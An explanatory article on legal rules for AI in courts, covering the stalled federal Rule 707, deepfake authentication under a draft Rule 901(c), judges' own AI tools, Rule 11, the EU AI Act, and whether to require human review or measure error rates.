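The comment period closed on 16 February 2026, after two hearings in January and more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). On 7 May the committee decided not to send the redraft out for comment. It wanted technology experts to examine the redraft first and help decide whether courts need the rule at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported a week later that no version could take effect for more than three years.

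The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the opening panel on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images). Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material.

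Rule 707 remains stalled after the meeting. Bellin's abstract, posted the same day, says the federal proposal did not survive its comment period, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Ontario may adopt rules on AI evidence before the US federal courts do. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026.

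### Fabricated recordings

When a recording might be a deepfake, the court has to decide, as it does not with DNA software, whether the recording is what the party offering it says it is. At present, that party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to think so. Testimony from a witness who identifies the voice is often enough.

Under a working draft of another rule, 901(c), a party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely authentic than not. The first requirement prevents lawyers from forcing an inquiry into every video just by saying it might be fake. It also puts the initial burden on the person who may be least able to meet it, such as a defendant with no money for a forensic expert.

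The committee is holding this rule in reserve because courts have reported few cases. Of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey, only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That figure doesn't include fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, but the committee learned of the case only because one judge mentioned it in a survey response.

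### Rules for the judge's own tools

A prosecutor may have to prove that a program is reliable before a jury can hear its conclusion. Evidence rules don't cover a judge's own legal research, so a judge can ask a chatbot about the law without proving that the chatbot is reliable.

Courts mostly regulate AI tools by making people responsible for checking their output. The federal judiciary's interim guidance, sent to courts in July 2025, advises judges and staff to verify AI-generated content independently and cautions them against delegating decisions to AI. New York's October 2025 interim policy requires training and limits judges and court staff to tools approved as technically safe.

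Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The same duty applies whether the signer, a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the text.

The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk those systems that providers intend for courts to use in researching facts and law or applying the law to a case. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure it. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it while remaining aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

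European judges would get a stated accuracy figure, which American judges mostly lack. Its value will depend on which questions the system was tested on, since a vendor could report an average over easy ones. The EU AI Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. It also classifies systems by the use their provider intends, so a judge who privately consults a general chatbot may get none of these protections.

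### Review or measurement

Williams argues that American-style rules require human review as a substitute for error rates that nobody has measured. Requiring a judge to read an AI-written memo doesn't ensure that the judge will catch its errors. Both law clerks in the earlier example would comply with such a rule, although one catches 40% of the tool's errors and the other catches none.

Williams's distinctions suggest that a useful measurement would have to specify the task and the version of the tool, and count errors of commission and omission separately. It would also have to report the two rates that make up appropriate reliance, since the court depends on both the tool and the reviewer.

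A court could collect some of this itself by planting 100 errors in practice memos and counting how many its clerks catch. This would estimate the share they catch to within about 10 percentage points. Some of the errors should be omitted precedents. Clerks who knew about the test would probably read more carefully, so the result would be closer to their best performance than to their usual one.

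Review rules still make somebody answerable for errors, which measuring accuracy can't do. The Georgia Supreme Court could suspend Deborah Leslie without knowing how often her software invented cases, because she had signed the state's briefs. A duty to check also applies to a new tool as soon as it comes out, whereas an accuracy test may be out of date within months.

It is hard to hold people responsible for errors they had no practical way to find. A lawyer who read every case the AI tool cited but missed a controlling case it left out did what most review rules ask, and has a better excuse than a lawyer who didn't look up a cited case. To decide whether the first lawyer was careless, a court would need to know how often the tool leaves out controlling cases and whether the lawyer could have known this.
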